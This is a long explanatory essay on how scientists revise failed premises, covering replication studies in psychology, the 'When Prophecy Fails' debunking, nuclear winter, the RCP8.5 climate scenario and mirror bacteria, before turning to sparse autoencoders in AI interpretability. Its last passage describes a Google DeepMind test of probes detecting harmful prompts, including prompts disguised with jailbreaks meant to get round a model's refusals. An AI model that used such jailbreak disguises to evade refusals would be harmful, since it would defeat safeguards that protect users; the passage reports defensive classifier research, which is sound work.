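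Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had been using control over grants and journals to keep others out. Fewer than 1% of the 452 stars sat on the panels that judge grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. The researchers think outsiders didn't want to challenge a leading figure, since the influx was largest where the dead scientist had been especially accomplished. Collaborators who were still alive could also discourage outsiders, particularly in close-knit subfields or where they had influence over funding and publication. The 2015 version concludes that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long".

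This supports a weaker version of Planck's remark. Prominent scientists seem to delay the arrival of different ideas, but 8.6% is a modest change. The study also counts papers rather than beliefs, so a star scientist might have changed her mind several times while outsiders stayed away out of deference.

### What psychologists believe after a replication

Scientists' beliefs are easier to observe directly in psychology, because researchers there have repeated many well-known experiments with new participants, often with disappointing results. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, a recent project, reported that 14 of 26 findings replicated and that the effects were on average less than half their original size.

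McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, studied how 1,096 psychologists responded to replication results. Each read summaries of three published experiments and estimated how large each effect really was, and how likely it was to be more than trivially small, defined as a difference between groups of more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Between a year and eighteen months later, the psychologists read the results of large replications and answered again.

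The two initial answers allowed McDiarmid to draw a bell curve of what each person had believed and how firmly. Combining this curve with the replication result gives the belief that the person should have reached under Bayes' rule if they trusted the replication. The standard therefore demands less movement from people who started out very sure. The average probabilities that an effect was more than trivial were:

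| What the evidence called for | Before | After | Bayesian standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less confidence | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| More confidence | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists lowered their confidence about 60% as much as they should have after discouraging replications, and raised it about 40% as much as they should have after encouraging ones. By a rough calculation from the averages, they treated the discouraging replications as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, when the standard implied about 30, and the encouraging ones as evidence with a ratio of 2, when it implied 18.

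McDiarmid found no sign that participants lost confidence in findings more slowly than they gained it, as they would have if they were protecting favourites, and little other evidence of motivated reasoning. Some participants had rated the replication's methods before knowing the result, and those with the most faith in the original effect didn't clearly become more critical of the methods afterwards. Participants who wanted a finding to be true lost more confidence than others, mainly because they had started with more. Among people with the same starting belief, those who were more invested ended up very slightly more confident. Expertise in confirmation bias made no difference, and intellectual humility helped a little.

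The Bayesian standard may be too demanding, because it assumes that the replication tested exactly the same effect as the original, which a psychologist might reasonably doubt. When McDiarmid looked only at cases where participants had given the replication the best possible ratings, their belief fell to 17%, against a standard of 4%. That gap of 13 percentage points is smaller than the 23 points in the full sample, so a good part of the apparent slowness there may reflect doubt about the replications. Participants may also have guessed the purpose of the study and tried to appear open-minded, in which case psychologists normally change their minds more slowly than the study found.

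Scientists in other fields have changed their minds too much in response to new results. In *How do scientists update their beliefs?*, Protzko and Simons (2019) asked 214 scientists who were running replications for their beliefs before collecting data, after seeing their own laboratory's results, and after seeing everyone's. When a result was not statistically significant, the scientists' belief in the hypothesis fell sharply, and the size of the measured effect made little difference. This was an overreaction, because a small study can easily miss a real effect, and a result just short of significance may be quite compatible with one.

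The two studies are less contradictory than they look if scientists respond mostly to whether a study found the predicted effect and too little to how strong the study is. They would then overreact to weak studies and underreact to very strong ones, such as the very large replications that McDiarmid used. Van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023), in *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, offer some support for this. They showed psychology researchers sets of four experiments on the same theory, and the researchers' belief in the theory rose with the number of significant results.

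Evidence that supports a claim can also leave many people's views unchanged. In one project, many teams analysed data on whether religious people report greater wellbeing. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* reports that 45% of the teams found the idea more plausible afterwards, 10% found it less plausible, and 45% didn't change their answer. But the teams answered on a four-point scale, so any that already strongly agreed couldn't give a higher answer.

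### What they go on citing

Published papers suggest much less revision than the surveys do. Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, examined four well-known psychology findings that had failed badly in replication. One was ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. The classic experiment, with 67 participants, found an effect of about two standard deviations, while a replication with 2,141 participants at 23 sites found an effect of 0.04. Another was money priming, the idea that reminders of money change people's social attitudes. The original study had 30 participants and the replication had 6,333. The other two claims were that seeing an American flag shifts people's politics and that people's facial expressions affect how amused they feel.

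Hardwicke and colleagues read papers published from the year before each replication until the end of 2019 that cited the original study, and judged whether each paper used the study to support the claimed effect. Authors had between three and five full years after the year of the replication to react. Favourable citations declined a little and unfavourable ones rose a little. Most papers that cited an original study didn't mention the replication. Among those that mentioned it but still cited the original favourably, only about half gave any argument for doing so.

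Some of these authors may have had a good argument against a replication. The ego-depletion replication, for instance, used a modified computer task instead of the classic procedure. But they could have made that argument in their papers, and most of them didn't mention the replication. Hardwicke and colleagues also cite a 2007 study by Tatsioni and others, which found that authors in medicine kept citing observational studies favourably after randomised trials had strongly contradicted them.

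Psychologists can change their minds while their literature hardly changes, for several reasons. McDiarmid showed the replication to every participant, whereas someone writing a paper may never have heard of it. People who stop believing in an effect may also stop writing about it, which leaves believers to do most of the citing. And researchers often cite a study out of habit, copying the citation from an earlier paper to support a sentence in the introduction. Citations are therefore a poor measure of what scientists privately think, but they still matter because students and outsiders learn what a field believes from what it publishes.

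### Losing confidence in one's own findings

Scientists also keep quiet about doubts they already have. In 2016 the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in the effects of "power poses", which her research had helped make famous. Her statement inspired the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) describe in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*. The project invited psychologists to publicly disown one of their own findings if they had lost confidence in it because of their own mistakes, not because someone else had failed to replicate it.

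The Loss-of-Confidence Project received 13 statements from researchers who no longer trusted one of their own findings. Julia Strand had reported that a pulsing circle on a screen reduced the effort needed to understand speech in noise, but later discovered that a programming error had slowed people's responses whenever the circle was absent. Christopher Chabris had tried several rules for discarding data on chess masters and kept an unusual one that suited the hypothesis. Simine Vazire had run many more analyses than she reported and chosen the most striking results, in a paper cited 740 times.

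Rohrer and colleagues also surveyed 316 scientists anonymously. 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings, and another 14% weren't sure whether they had. Only 17% of the losses of confidence were public. About half of those who had lost confidence blamed questionable research practices, such as reporting only the analyses that gave favorable results.

Of those who had kept quiet, 68% said they didn't feel sure enough, which was the most common reason. Few scientists are as cautious about announcing a discovery, though the reason sounds conscientious. Nearly half of those who kept quiet thought a public statement unnecessary because the finding had attracted little attention. A third worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings, and a quarter about how others would see them.

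These percentages may not hold for scientists in general. Rohrer and colleagues recruited through social media and mailing lists, some of them devoted to research methods, and people who follow these are probably more self-critical than most scientists. The gap between private doubt and public correction is large enough that it would probably still appear in a more representative sample, though its size might differ.

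### When Prophecy Fails

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is a much more popular source on failed predictions, and a more discouraging one. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. According to the book, the group had mostly avoided publicity until then, but when neither the flood nor the saucers came, its members believed more firmly than before and began trying to win converts. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people find conflicting beliefs uncomfortable and adjust some of them to relieve the discomfort.

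Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, examined Festinger's newly unsealed papers and the UFO magazines of the time, and concludes that the central claims of *When Prophecy Fails* are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due, and Charles Laughead, one of Martin's two main followers, had already published her prophecy in a magazine. The book also describes similar events differently depending on their date. In early December, Martin and another believer spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the book includes this in a period when the group supposedly did little recruiting. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive on an earlier date, Martin spent an hour and a half with a visiting airman, and the book presents this as a good example of the group's new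 zeal.

The researchers also helped create what they reported. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he openly mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out. When Laughead came after him, Riecken asked for help with his wavering faith, and Laughead gave a speech that included the line "I can't afford to doubt". Riecken then went back in and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote only afterwards that the group's goodness had prevented the flood, and this message became the book's main example of believers explaining away a failure.

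The group soon broke up. Within months Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and she never defended the prediction in the 24 volumes of her later teachings. Other researchers studied failed prophecies among Pentecostals, a Baha'i sect and Jehovah's Witnesses, and mostly found that belief or recruitment suffered. Kelly adds that scholars tend to overestimate how often such groups survive, because the ones that fall apart are harder to find.

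Kelly's evidence is strongest on the recruitment before the predicted flood and on Riecken's interference, and weaker on what people privately believed. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife recanted, and they and Martin went on believing in messages from space for years. Kelly answers that the book was about one specific prophecy, which is a fair criticism of the book. But Martin and the Laugheads gave up a forecast while keeping the premise behind it, much as Lakatos described scientists protecting the core of a theory. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that some people don't think Kelly completely overturns the classic account. At the least, the case is not proof that people who predict a catastrophe become more convinced when it doesn't arrive.

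### Fields with few experiments to repeat

Most premises about AI risk have never been tested by anything like a replication. The psychologists could move from 63% to 28% because the disputed effect had been measured again in thousands of new participants. McDiarmid's standard for how far each person should have moved also depends on the replication, which had a known margin of error. Nobody has a comparable figure for eight weeks of argument about extinction, so the concerned group may have moved too little, too much or about the right amount.

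The psychologists also had less at stake. For most of them, the idea that a flag influences voters is not a foundational assumption, and they could presumably drop it without changing their own work. If they went only 60% of the way with excellent evidence, people whose careers rest on a premise will probably go less far on weaker evidence, and a field that revised its premises as readily as they did would be doing well.

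One of McDiarmid's measurements would work in a field without replications. Some of the psychologists had predicted how they would respond to various possible results. They expected discouraging results to lower their confidence to 31% on average, and it fell to 28%. They expected encouraging results to raise it to 70%, and it rose to 80%. People who can predict their own reactions this well can be held to those predictions, even in a field that can't agree on what the correct reaction would be.

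The citation method would work too. Someone could count how many of the papers and essays that rely on a premise, such as a sudden jump in AI capability, mention the best evidence against it. This wouldn't require deciding who is right. Authors in psychology mostly failed that test when the contrary evidence was about as clear as it ever gets, so a poor score in AI safety would be worth knowing but not unusual.

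The study of dead scientists is harder to apply to AI safety. Azoulay and colleagues warn against extending it to fields organised differently from the life sciences. AI safety has a few very prominent figures whom outsiders may hesitate to challenge, but it has also grown so fast that newcomers can change its views while those figures are still alive.

AI safety researchers may need to revise their premises faster than scientists in other fields usually do. *Theory-Refuting Findings in Psychology* (2025) argues that Popper, Kuhn and Lakatos all paid too little attention to what researchers lose by ignoring findings that refute a theory. Astronomers lost little by keeping Newton's theory for half a century while Mercury's orbit remained unexplained. If human-level AI arrives within a decade or two, as some people expect, a safety researcher who keeps a false premise for even half as long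 as the astronomers did could spend all the available time on the wrong problem.

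## Nuclear winter, climate scenarios and mirror bacteria

Scientists who study nuclear war and climate change rely on models and indirect evidence, as AI safety researchers do, because they cannot rerun a war or a century of carbon emissions the way psychologists can rerun an experiment. Their record is therefore a closer comparison for AI safety than psychology's, and it is mixed. Physicists and climate scientists have argued about nuclear winter for more than forty years. Climate researchers took about nine years to replace a scenario that critics had shown to be very unlikely. Biologists who had hoped to build mirror-image bacteria seem to have turned against the idea as soon as they had studied the dangers properly.

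### Nuclear winter

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could block much of the Sun's light. Richard Turco, an atmospheric scientist, realised that the loss of sunlight could cause severe cooling and, according to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), coined the term "nuclear winter". In 1983 Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan published their calculations in *Science*. They concluded that a war between the United States and the Soviet Union could leave much of the Earth's land dark and freezing for months, with inland temperatures of around −25°C.

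Sagan wrote that the human species might die out, and called for cuts to fewer than 1,000 nuclear weapons worldwide. If the nuclear winter theory was right, even a country that destroyed its enemy in a surprise attack would suffer disastrously from the smoke. This would weaken the case for a first strike. The Reagan administration was building up its arsenal at the time.

The theory is a chain of causes, and the cooling follows only if every link holds. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, describes the chain in detail. In outline:

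1. Heat from the explosions sets fire to cities. The blast puts out some of the flames but also leaves smouldering rubble that can start new fires.
2. Where there is enough fuel and the weather is right, separate fires merge into a firestorm with a powerful column of rising air. Where there is less fuel, the wind drives the fire along a front.
3. The fires produce soot, which absorbs sunlight.
4. Soot in the lower atmosphere settles or washes out within days or weeks. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years.
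5. Less sunlight reaches the ground, so the land cools, rainfall decreases and harvests fail.

The most extreme forecasts were soon revised. *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986), by Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, presented milder results. That November, the physicist Russell Seitz announced in the Wall Street Journal that the theory had been "laid to rest". His article, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, greatly overstated the case. Large studies in the 1980s moderated the worst predictions but still found that a war between the superpowers would cool the planet catastrophically, as the historian Andrew Ross recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025). Truthdig's *Nuclear War Would Set Off Climate Catastrophe* reports that the original group redid its calculations around the time the Soviet Union collapsed and reduced its estimate of the threat.

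Other critics hardly engaged with the results. Edward Teller, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Ross points out that Teller did not directly deny that the climate might cool, but said that too much was uncertain for anyone to know. It was reasonable to say this about the fires, but the same uncertainty was just as good a reason to worry.

Research on nuclear winter largely died down when the Cold War ended, according to a Johns Hopkins APL report (2024). The question was still unsettled, but it was less urgent because a war between the superpowers had become less likely.

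Several of the same scientists revived the subject in 2007, when they began to study smaller wars. In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, Alan Robock and colleagues simulated a war in which 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, together holding less than 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's arsenals, hit cities in the subtropics. The simulated cooling was milder than in the old studies of a superpower war, but it lasted longer because sunlight heated the smoke, which rose high into the stratosphere.

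In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014), Michael Mills and colleagues assumed that 100 bombs in a war between India and Pakistan would put about 5 million tonnes of soot into the air. They calculated that the soot in the stratosphere would take 8.7 years to fall to 37% of its starting amount, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier studies. At that rate, about a third of the soot would remain after ten years, whereas the earlier estimates imply between 8% and 21%.

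In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, modelled the same war and got a very different result. Their *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* found only small, brief temperature changes, mostly around the Arctic. Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019) reports that they accepted a similar amount of soot, with about 4 million tons of carbon entering the air, but found that it would not stay there.

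Each group could claim that better modelling supported its conclusions. Mills told UCAR, in *Regional nuclear war would have global reach*, that the effects looked more severe as the picture became more detailed. But the two groups had added detail to different stages of the process. Mills and colleagues started with soot already in the air and used a more complete model of the upper atmosphere and the oceans. Reisner and colleagues started with the fireball and simulated how the fire would spread and how high its smoke would rise.

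| Link | Robock, Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues | National Academies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of soot | About 5 million tonnes | About 4 million tons | Highly uncertain |
| Kind of fire and height of the soot | Cities hold a lot of fuel, and the smoke rises into the stratosphere and stays | Too little soot gets high enough and stays | Existing fire models are often inadequate |
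| Cooling if a lot of soot gets that high | Severe | Not the main dispute | Studies largely agree that it would be substantial |

Robock, Toon and a colleague published a critical comment on the Los Alamos paper in 2019, and Reisner and colleagues replied in the same journal, but neither ended the dispute. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) was more useful because it modelled individual fires and then fed their soot into a climate model. ZME Science reports that, in its simulations, the world cooled by 1 to 1.5°C if the bombs burned dense city centres, and by little or nothing if they burned only suburbs. Both groups may therefore be roughly right about the fires they had in mind, but it is still unclear which kind a real war would start.

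The National Academies committee did no modelling of its own and largely avoided saying which group it found more credible. It judged that uncertainty was especially large about the fires, their emissions, and how people would respond. Researchers don't know well how much there is to burn in modern cities, how closely the city fires of past wars resemble those of a future one, or how much of the rising soot rain would wash out. The committee also criticised some older work for assuming tens of thousands of warheads, or that a country would use its whole arsenal, when about half seems more likely. It proposed that different groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate modellers have done for decades. This could show how much of the disagreement comes from the fires each group assumes and how much from the models.

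Ross thinks that institutional interests explain much of the disagreement. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe cooling, and scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it, in the 1980s and again since 2018. Ross also complains that the laboratories don't collaborate with the university scientists, who learn of their work from conferences and publications. This pattern doesn't show who is biased. Sagan wanted disarmament as much as Teller wanted new weapons, and the laboratories' doubts could come from expertise, since one would expect their scientists to know a lot about fireballs. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. The United States abstained in the vote to create it, and China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote in favour.

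### The highest climate scenario

Climate researchers have an advantage over people who study nuclear war because new emissions figures come out every year. They were still slow to correct a mistake about where emissions were heading.

To project future warming, climate modellers have to assume how much greenhouse gas people will emit. In 2011 researchers published four standard pathways for them to use. The highest was RCP8.5, named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra energy that the Earth would be trapping by 2100. It assumed no climate policy, with annual carbon dioxide emissions tripling by 2100 and the world burning five times as much coal. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, projected 4.3°C of warming under this pathway by the last two decades of the century.

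The designers meant it as a high case. It sat at about the 90th percentile of the scenarios without climate policy published by then, according to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*. Detlef van Vuuren, one of the leading scenario designers, told them it had never been "a likely outcome". But many papers called it "business as usual", which suggested that the world would end up there unless governments acted. The people who held the mistaken premise were therefore mostly the scenario's users.

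Zeke Hausfather, Glen Peters and Piers Forster partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. In *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026), they add that the pathway did not look far-fetched when it came out, because global emissions had risen by 30% in a decade and clean energy was expensive. Climate modellers also had little reason to examine the coal assumptions. As the NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt explains in RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), a climate model responds only to the emissions, whatever produced them, so modellers mainly needed a low, a middle and a high case.

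Actual emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s. Their growth then slowed, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5, one of the middle pathways. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that a fivefold rise in coal use was "exceptionally unlikely", and questioned whether there was enough recoverable coal. The criticism became widely known in January 2020, when Hausfather and Peters, in *Emissions*, asked people to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one.

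Defenders of RCP8.5 responded in different ways, and some of them conceded the critics' main point. Schmidt wrote in *BAU wow wow* (2020) that dropping the phrase "business as usual" was fine but "just not very substantive". Michael Mann, another climate scientist, objected the day the commentary appeared. He noted in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020) that a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather. This was a fair warning about how people would use the claim, but it did not affect whether the claim was true.

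Schwalm and colleagues reported in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) that the pathway came within 1% of total historical emissions and was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. The first result is weak evidence for RCP8.5, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because the pathways had only recently begun to diverge and any of them would have matched most of the historical total. The projection to mid-century was stronger evidence, but it depended on policy forecasts and provided little evidence about the later decades, when most of RCP8.5's coal use occurs.

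As late as 2021, Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote that the "business as usual" description of RCP8.5 "remains 100% accurate". Roger Pielke, a long-standing critic of the scenario, quotes them in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (2026). The description was accurate under one definition, since RCP8.5 did describe a world with no climate policy. But many scenarios with much lower emissions also described such a world, and most readers would take "business as usual" to mean the future they should expect.

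The official replacement came in April 2026. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues wrote that emissions as high as those of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible". They gave the falling cost of renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions as reasons. The final versions followed by mid-July, and Hausfather's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026) compares them with the previous generation:

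| | Previous scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest warming in 2100 | 1.5°C | 1.6°C |
| Highest warming in 2100 | 4.7°C | 3.3°C |
| Continuing today's policies | No equivalent | 2.9°C |

The top of the range had been between 4.6 and 4.9°C in each of the three previous IPCC cycles. Pielke calculates in *The Retreat Continues* (2026) that fossil fuels emit 3,438 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100 in the new high scenario, compared with 7,380 billion in SSP5-8.5. The designers also revised the optimistic end, because they no longer consider it plausible that the world can avoid at least a temporary rise above 1.5°C.

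Much of the delay was procedural. The designers met in June 2023, consulted about 80 advisers, held an open review and submitted their paper in December 2024. It appeared sixteen months later. The previous round was even slower, taking from 2015 to 2020 to get from the first scenario data to the final climate simulations. Van Vuuren and colleagues admit that its projections were somewhat outdated by the time the results came out. In his RealClimate post, Schmidt describes the new scenarios as a routine update and is impatient with people who treat them as an admission of fault. But he also calls a decade between updates "way too long" and thinks annual ones should be possible.

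Researchers are still using the old high-end scenarios. Pielke's *Media Coverage (or not) of RCP8.5 RIP* (2026) counts more than 2,600 studies that used them in the first months of 2026. Schmidt gives two examples of good uses. In models, the Greenland ice sheet melted more slowly than it did in reality, even under RCP8.5, so an exaggerated input could partly compensate for the models' slow melting. And to study a world 4°C warmer, researchers need simulations that get that warm. A count of citations can't separate these uses from papers that present a high-end scenario as a forecast, so it doesn't show how many studies misused one.

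How slow the field was depends on when the premise became false. Pielke doesn't accept that cheap renewables or climate policy made RCP8.5 implausible, while Chris Smith, one of the designers of the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that it was not implausible in 2010 and that people have since made it so. Hausfather and colleagues, in between, think that a tripling of emissions may never have been very plausible but that a doubling was. They also reject comparing today's expectations with RCP8.5, which would credit policy and technology with preventing 1.7°C of warming. Compared with the average scenario without climate policy, which reaches about 3.5°C, expected warming has fallen by around 0.7°C. On any of these accounts, calling RCP8.5 the likely outcome was already a mistake in 2011, because it was then at the 90th percentile.

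Mann's fear about political misuse came true. In May 2025 a White House executive order listed the use of RCP8.5 among examples of misleading science, and a year later President Trump announced that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC had made no such admission, and it doesn't design the scenarios. Scientists who expect this reaction have a reason to delay a correction. But waiting probably didn't help them, because their opponents could quote more papers each year that treated the worst case as likely.

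### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things use almost exclusively one form of each. Proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, for example, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite forms, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made entirely of these reversed molecules. Nobody has built one, but several prominent biologists used to consider it a long-term goal.

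In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, came with a 299-page technical report. The group included specialists in immunology and ecology, as well as people who worked on mirror molecules and synthetic cells, such as the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak and the genome researcher Craig Venter. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (2026), several of the scientists had hoped to see mirror organisms but changed their minds because of their own analysis.

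Their argument starts from the fact that living things recognise one another by the shape of their molecules. Immune systems detect bacteria partly by molecules that fit their receptors, and a reversed molecule may not fit. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check would have the same trouble. A mirror bacterium could not digest many ordinary nutrients, but some simple ones, such as glycerol, have no handedness, so it might find enough to live on. If it escaped from a laboratory, it could spread with few natural enemies. McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (2024) reports that the researchers feared fatal infections in people and the extinction of vulnerable plants and animals.

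The scientists changed their minds by putting together facts that were mostly known already, not because an experiment forced them to. They probably found the conclusion easier to accept because they had worked it out themselves. They also had very little to give up, since dropping a distant goal doesn't require anyone to retract papers or close a laboratory. The 2024 group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years. Researchers could also keep making mirror drugs, because the warning was about organisms that reproduce.

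The speed of this change is hard to judge because the analysis and the change of mind became public together, so outsiders never saw how long the authors had hesitated. Only researchers who agreed signed the article, so it shows that some leading researchers changed their minds, but not what share of the people who once wanted mirror organisms did.

There have since been doubts about the biology. The Russian-language news site kz24.news, in *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life", 2026), reports that British government science advisers thought the reversed structure might handicap the bacterium as well as protect it, because a bacterium whose molecules don't fit those of its host may find it harder to infect the host's cells. This is a good objection to the more confident forecasts of disaster. It would matter less if the bacterium only needed to enter through a wound and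 multiply in tissue that didn't resist it, though nobody has observed a mirror bacterium doing either.

The warning has gained support anyway. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board issued a similar one in 2026, and in July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone in the world from creating mirror life. If governments succeed, nobody will find out whether a whole mirror bacterium would have been dangerous. Biologists can still test parts of the argument safely, for example by checking how immune cells respond to mirror proteins. But they deliberately changed course before the evidence was complete, because they want to prevent the experiment that would settle the question. Their quick reversal may have been wise even if the danger turns out to be small.

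### What made the fast case fast

A single case can have several lags, depending on which claim one follows and when the evidence against it became serious. These are rough figures:

| Premise | Serious challenge | What happened | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superpower war would bring the most extreme freezing | Milder models by 1986 | Follow-up studies soon moderated it, and the original group did so around 1990 | Up to about 4 years |
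| A regional nuclear war would cool the world for years | Los Alamos model, 2018 | Still disputed | 8 years so far |
| RCP8.5 is where the world is heading without climate action | Criticism of its coal use, 2017 | New scenarios replaced it in 2026 | 9 years |
| Mirror organisms are a good long-term goal | The scientists' own analysis, published in 2024 | Several former supporters warned against them | Too short to see from outside |

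Better feedback doesn't explain why some fields revised their assumptions faster than others. Climate researchers had the best feedback, with new emissions measurements every year, yet they took nine years. Researchers studying mirror bacteria had no direct test. The yearly emissions data were less informative early on, because pathways that differ enormously by 2100 are close together for the first decade. By the late 2010s the data did show emissions falling below RCP8.5, but the scenario was still labeled "business as usual" for several more years.

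The number of people involved matters mostly when they all have to change an assumption at the same time. Dozens of modelling centres use the same climate scenarios so that they can compare results, and a group that abandoned RCP8.5 early could no longer have compared its results with the others'. The mirror bacteria article had 38 authors, who only had to persuade one another. But the community that studies nuclear winter is also small and has been stuck for years, so having few people involved is not enough to get assumptions revised.

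Investment and political stakes fit the record better. Climate researchers had built tens of thousands of papers on the high-end scenarios, and the nuclear dispute bears on whether a first strike makes sense. No industry, army or political party backed mirror bacteria. The biologists also had an easier decision, because they would lose little by stopping if they were wrong about the danger. A mistaken climate model could be disastrous for a government that gave up or kept nuclear weapons because of it.

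There are too few cases to separate these causes, and the evidence also differed in quality. The university scientists who still expect severe cooling after a regional war may have good reason to, since the Los Alamos result depends on the least understood step in the causal chain. People who still called RCP8.5 "business as usual" in 2021 had much less justification.

The biologists who wanted to build mirror bacteria also worked with immunologists and ecologists who could assess what the organism might do, and they published one analysis together. The two nuclear groups mostly publish papers disputing each other's work, and for years the energy modellers and climate scientists exchanged data without discussing the assumptions behind it. AI safety researchers would have much more to give up than the mirror biologists did in 2024, because the technology already exists, companies have invested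 enormous sums in it, and many researchers have built careers on particular premises.

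## Changing a research programme after its premise fails

The biologists who turned against mirror bacteria only had to drop a plan. Researchers who have already built a programme on a failed premise also have to decide which projects to stop, which tools to keep and what to tell the people who copied them. Two programmes in AI safety have faced these decisions. One is interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The other is agent foundations, a mathematical theory of ideal agents that MIRI hoped would help people align advanced AI.

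### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A neuron in a neural network adds up many numbers, each with its own weight, and passes on one number, its activation. If each neuron responded to only one thing, researchers could interpret a network by listing those things. But in InceptionV1, a Google image model from 2014, they found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They call such neurons polysemantic.

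Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features (roughly, concepts). According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons have to help represent several. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* says that many researchers and grantmakers confuse the hypothesis with the observation that neurons are polysemantic. The difference matters because neurons could look polysemantic for some other reason.

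For example, a network with two neurons could use superposition to represent three features as arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. It could then detect each feature by measuring how far the activations point along that feature's arrow. If only one feature is present, the measurement is 1 along its own arrow and −0.5 along the others, which the network can treat as zero. If two are present, the measurement along each of their arrows is only 0.5. The network can save space this way as long as the features rarely occur together. With thousands of neurons, there is room for a huge number of almost perpendicular arrows, which interfere much less.

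If networks work like this, researchers have to separate the features before they can study them. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to do this:

1. Researchers run a language model on a great deal of text and record its activations at one point in the network. This gives a list of numbers, x, for each word or piece of a word.
2. The SAE's encoder turns x into a much longer list, f, with one number for each of its "latents". There may be more than 100,000 of these.
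3. Its decoder adds up a fixed direction, d, for each latent, scaled by that latent's number. With a constant b, the result is an approximation of the original: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
4. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty for using latents. As Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains, the penalty leaves only a small set of features active for any given piece of text.
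5. People or language models read the passages that activate a latent and work out what it seems to stand for.

Many researchers hoped that the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) would be the concepts the model really uses. Nobody has a list of those concepts, so researchers mostly judged an SAE by how accurately it rebuilt the model's activations from a few latents.

### The test at Google DeepMind

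In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a different kind of test. They reasoned that SAEs should already let people do something new if they were ever going to help with ambitious tasks. They tested SAEs on detecting whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful.

The team trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with disguises that hadn't appeared in training. Some harmful prompts carried jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for a harmless operation on it, such as repeating it in capitals.

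The baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations with the weights fitted to labelled examples. Smith and colleagues expected the probe to do better on familiar prompts and a classifier built from a few SAE latents to do better on unfamiliar ones, because the classifier would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

They found instead that the linear probe did better than the SAE latents. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

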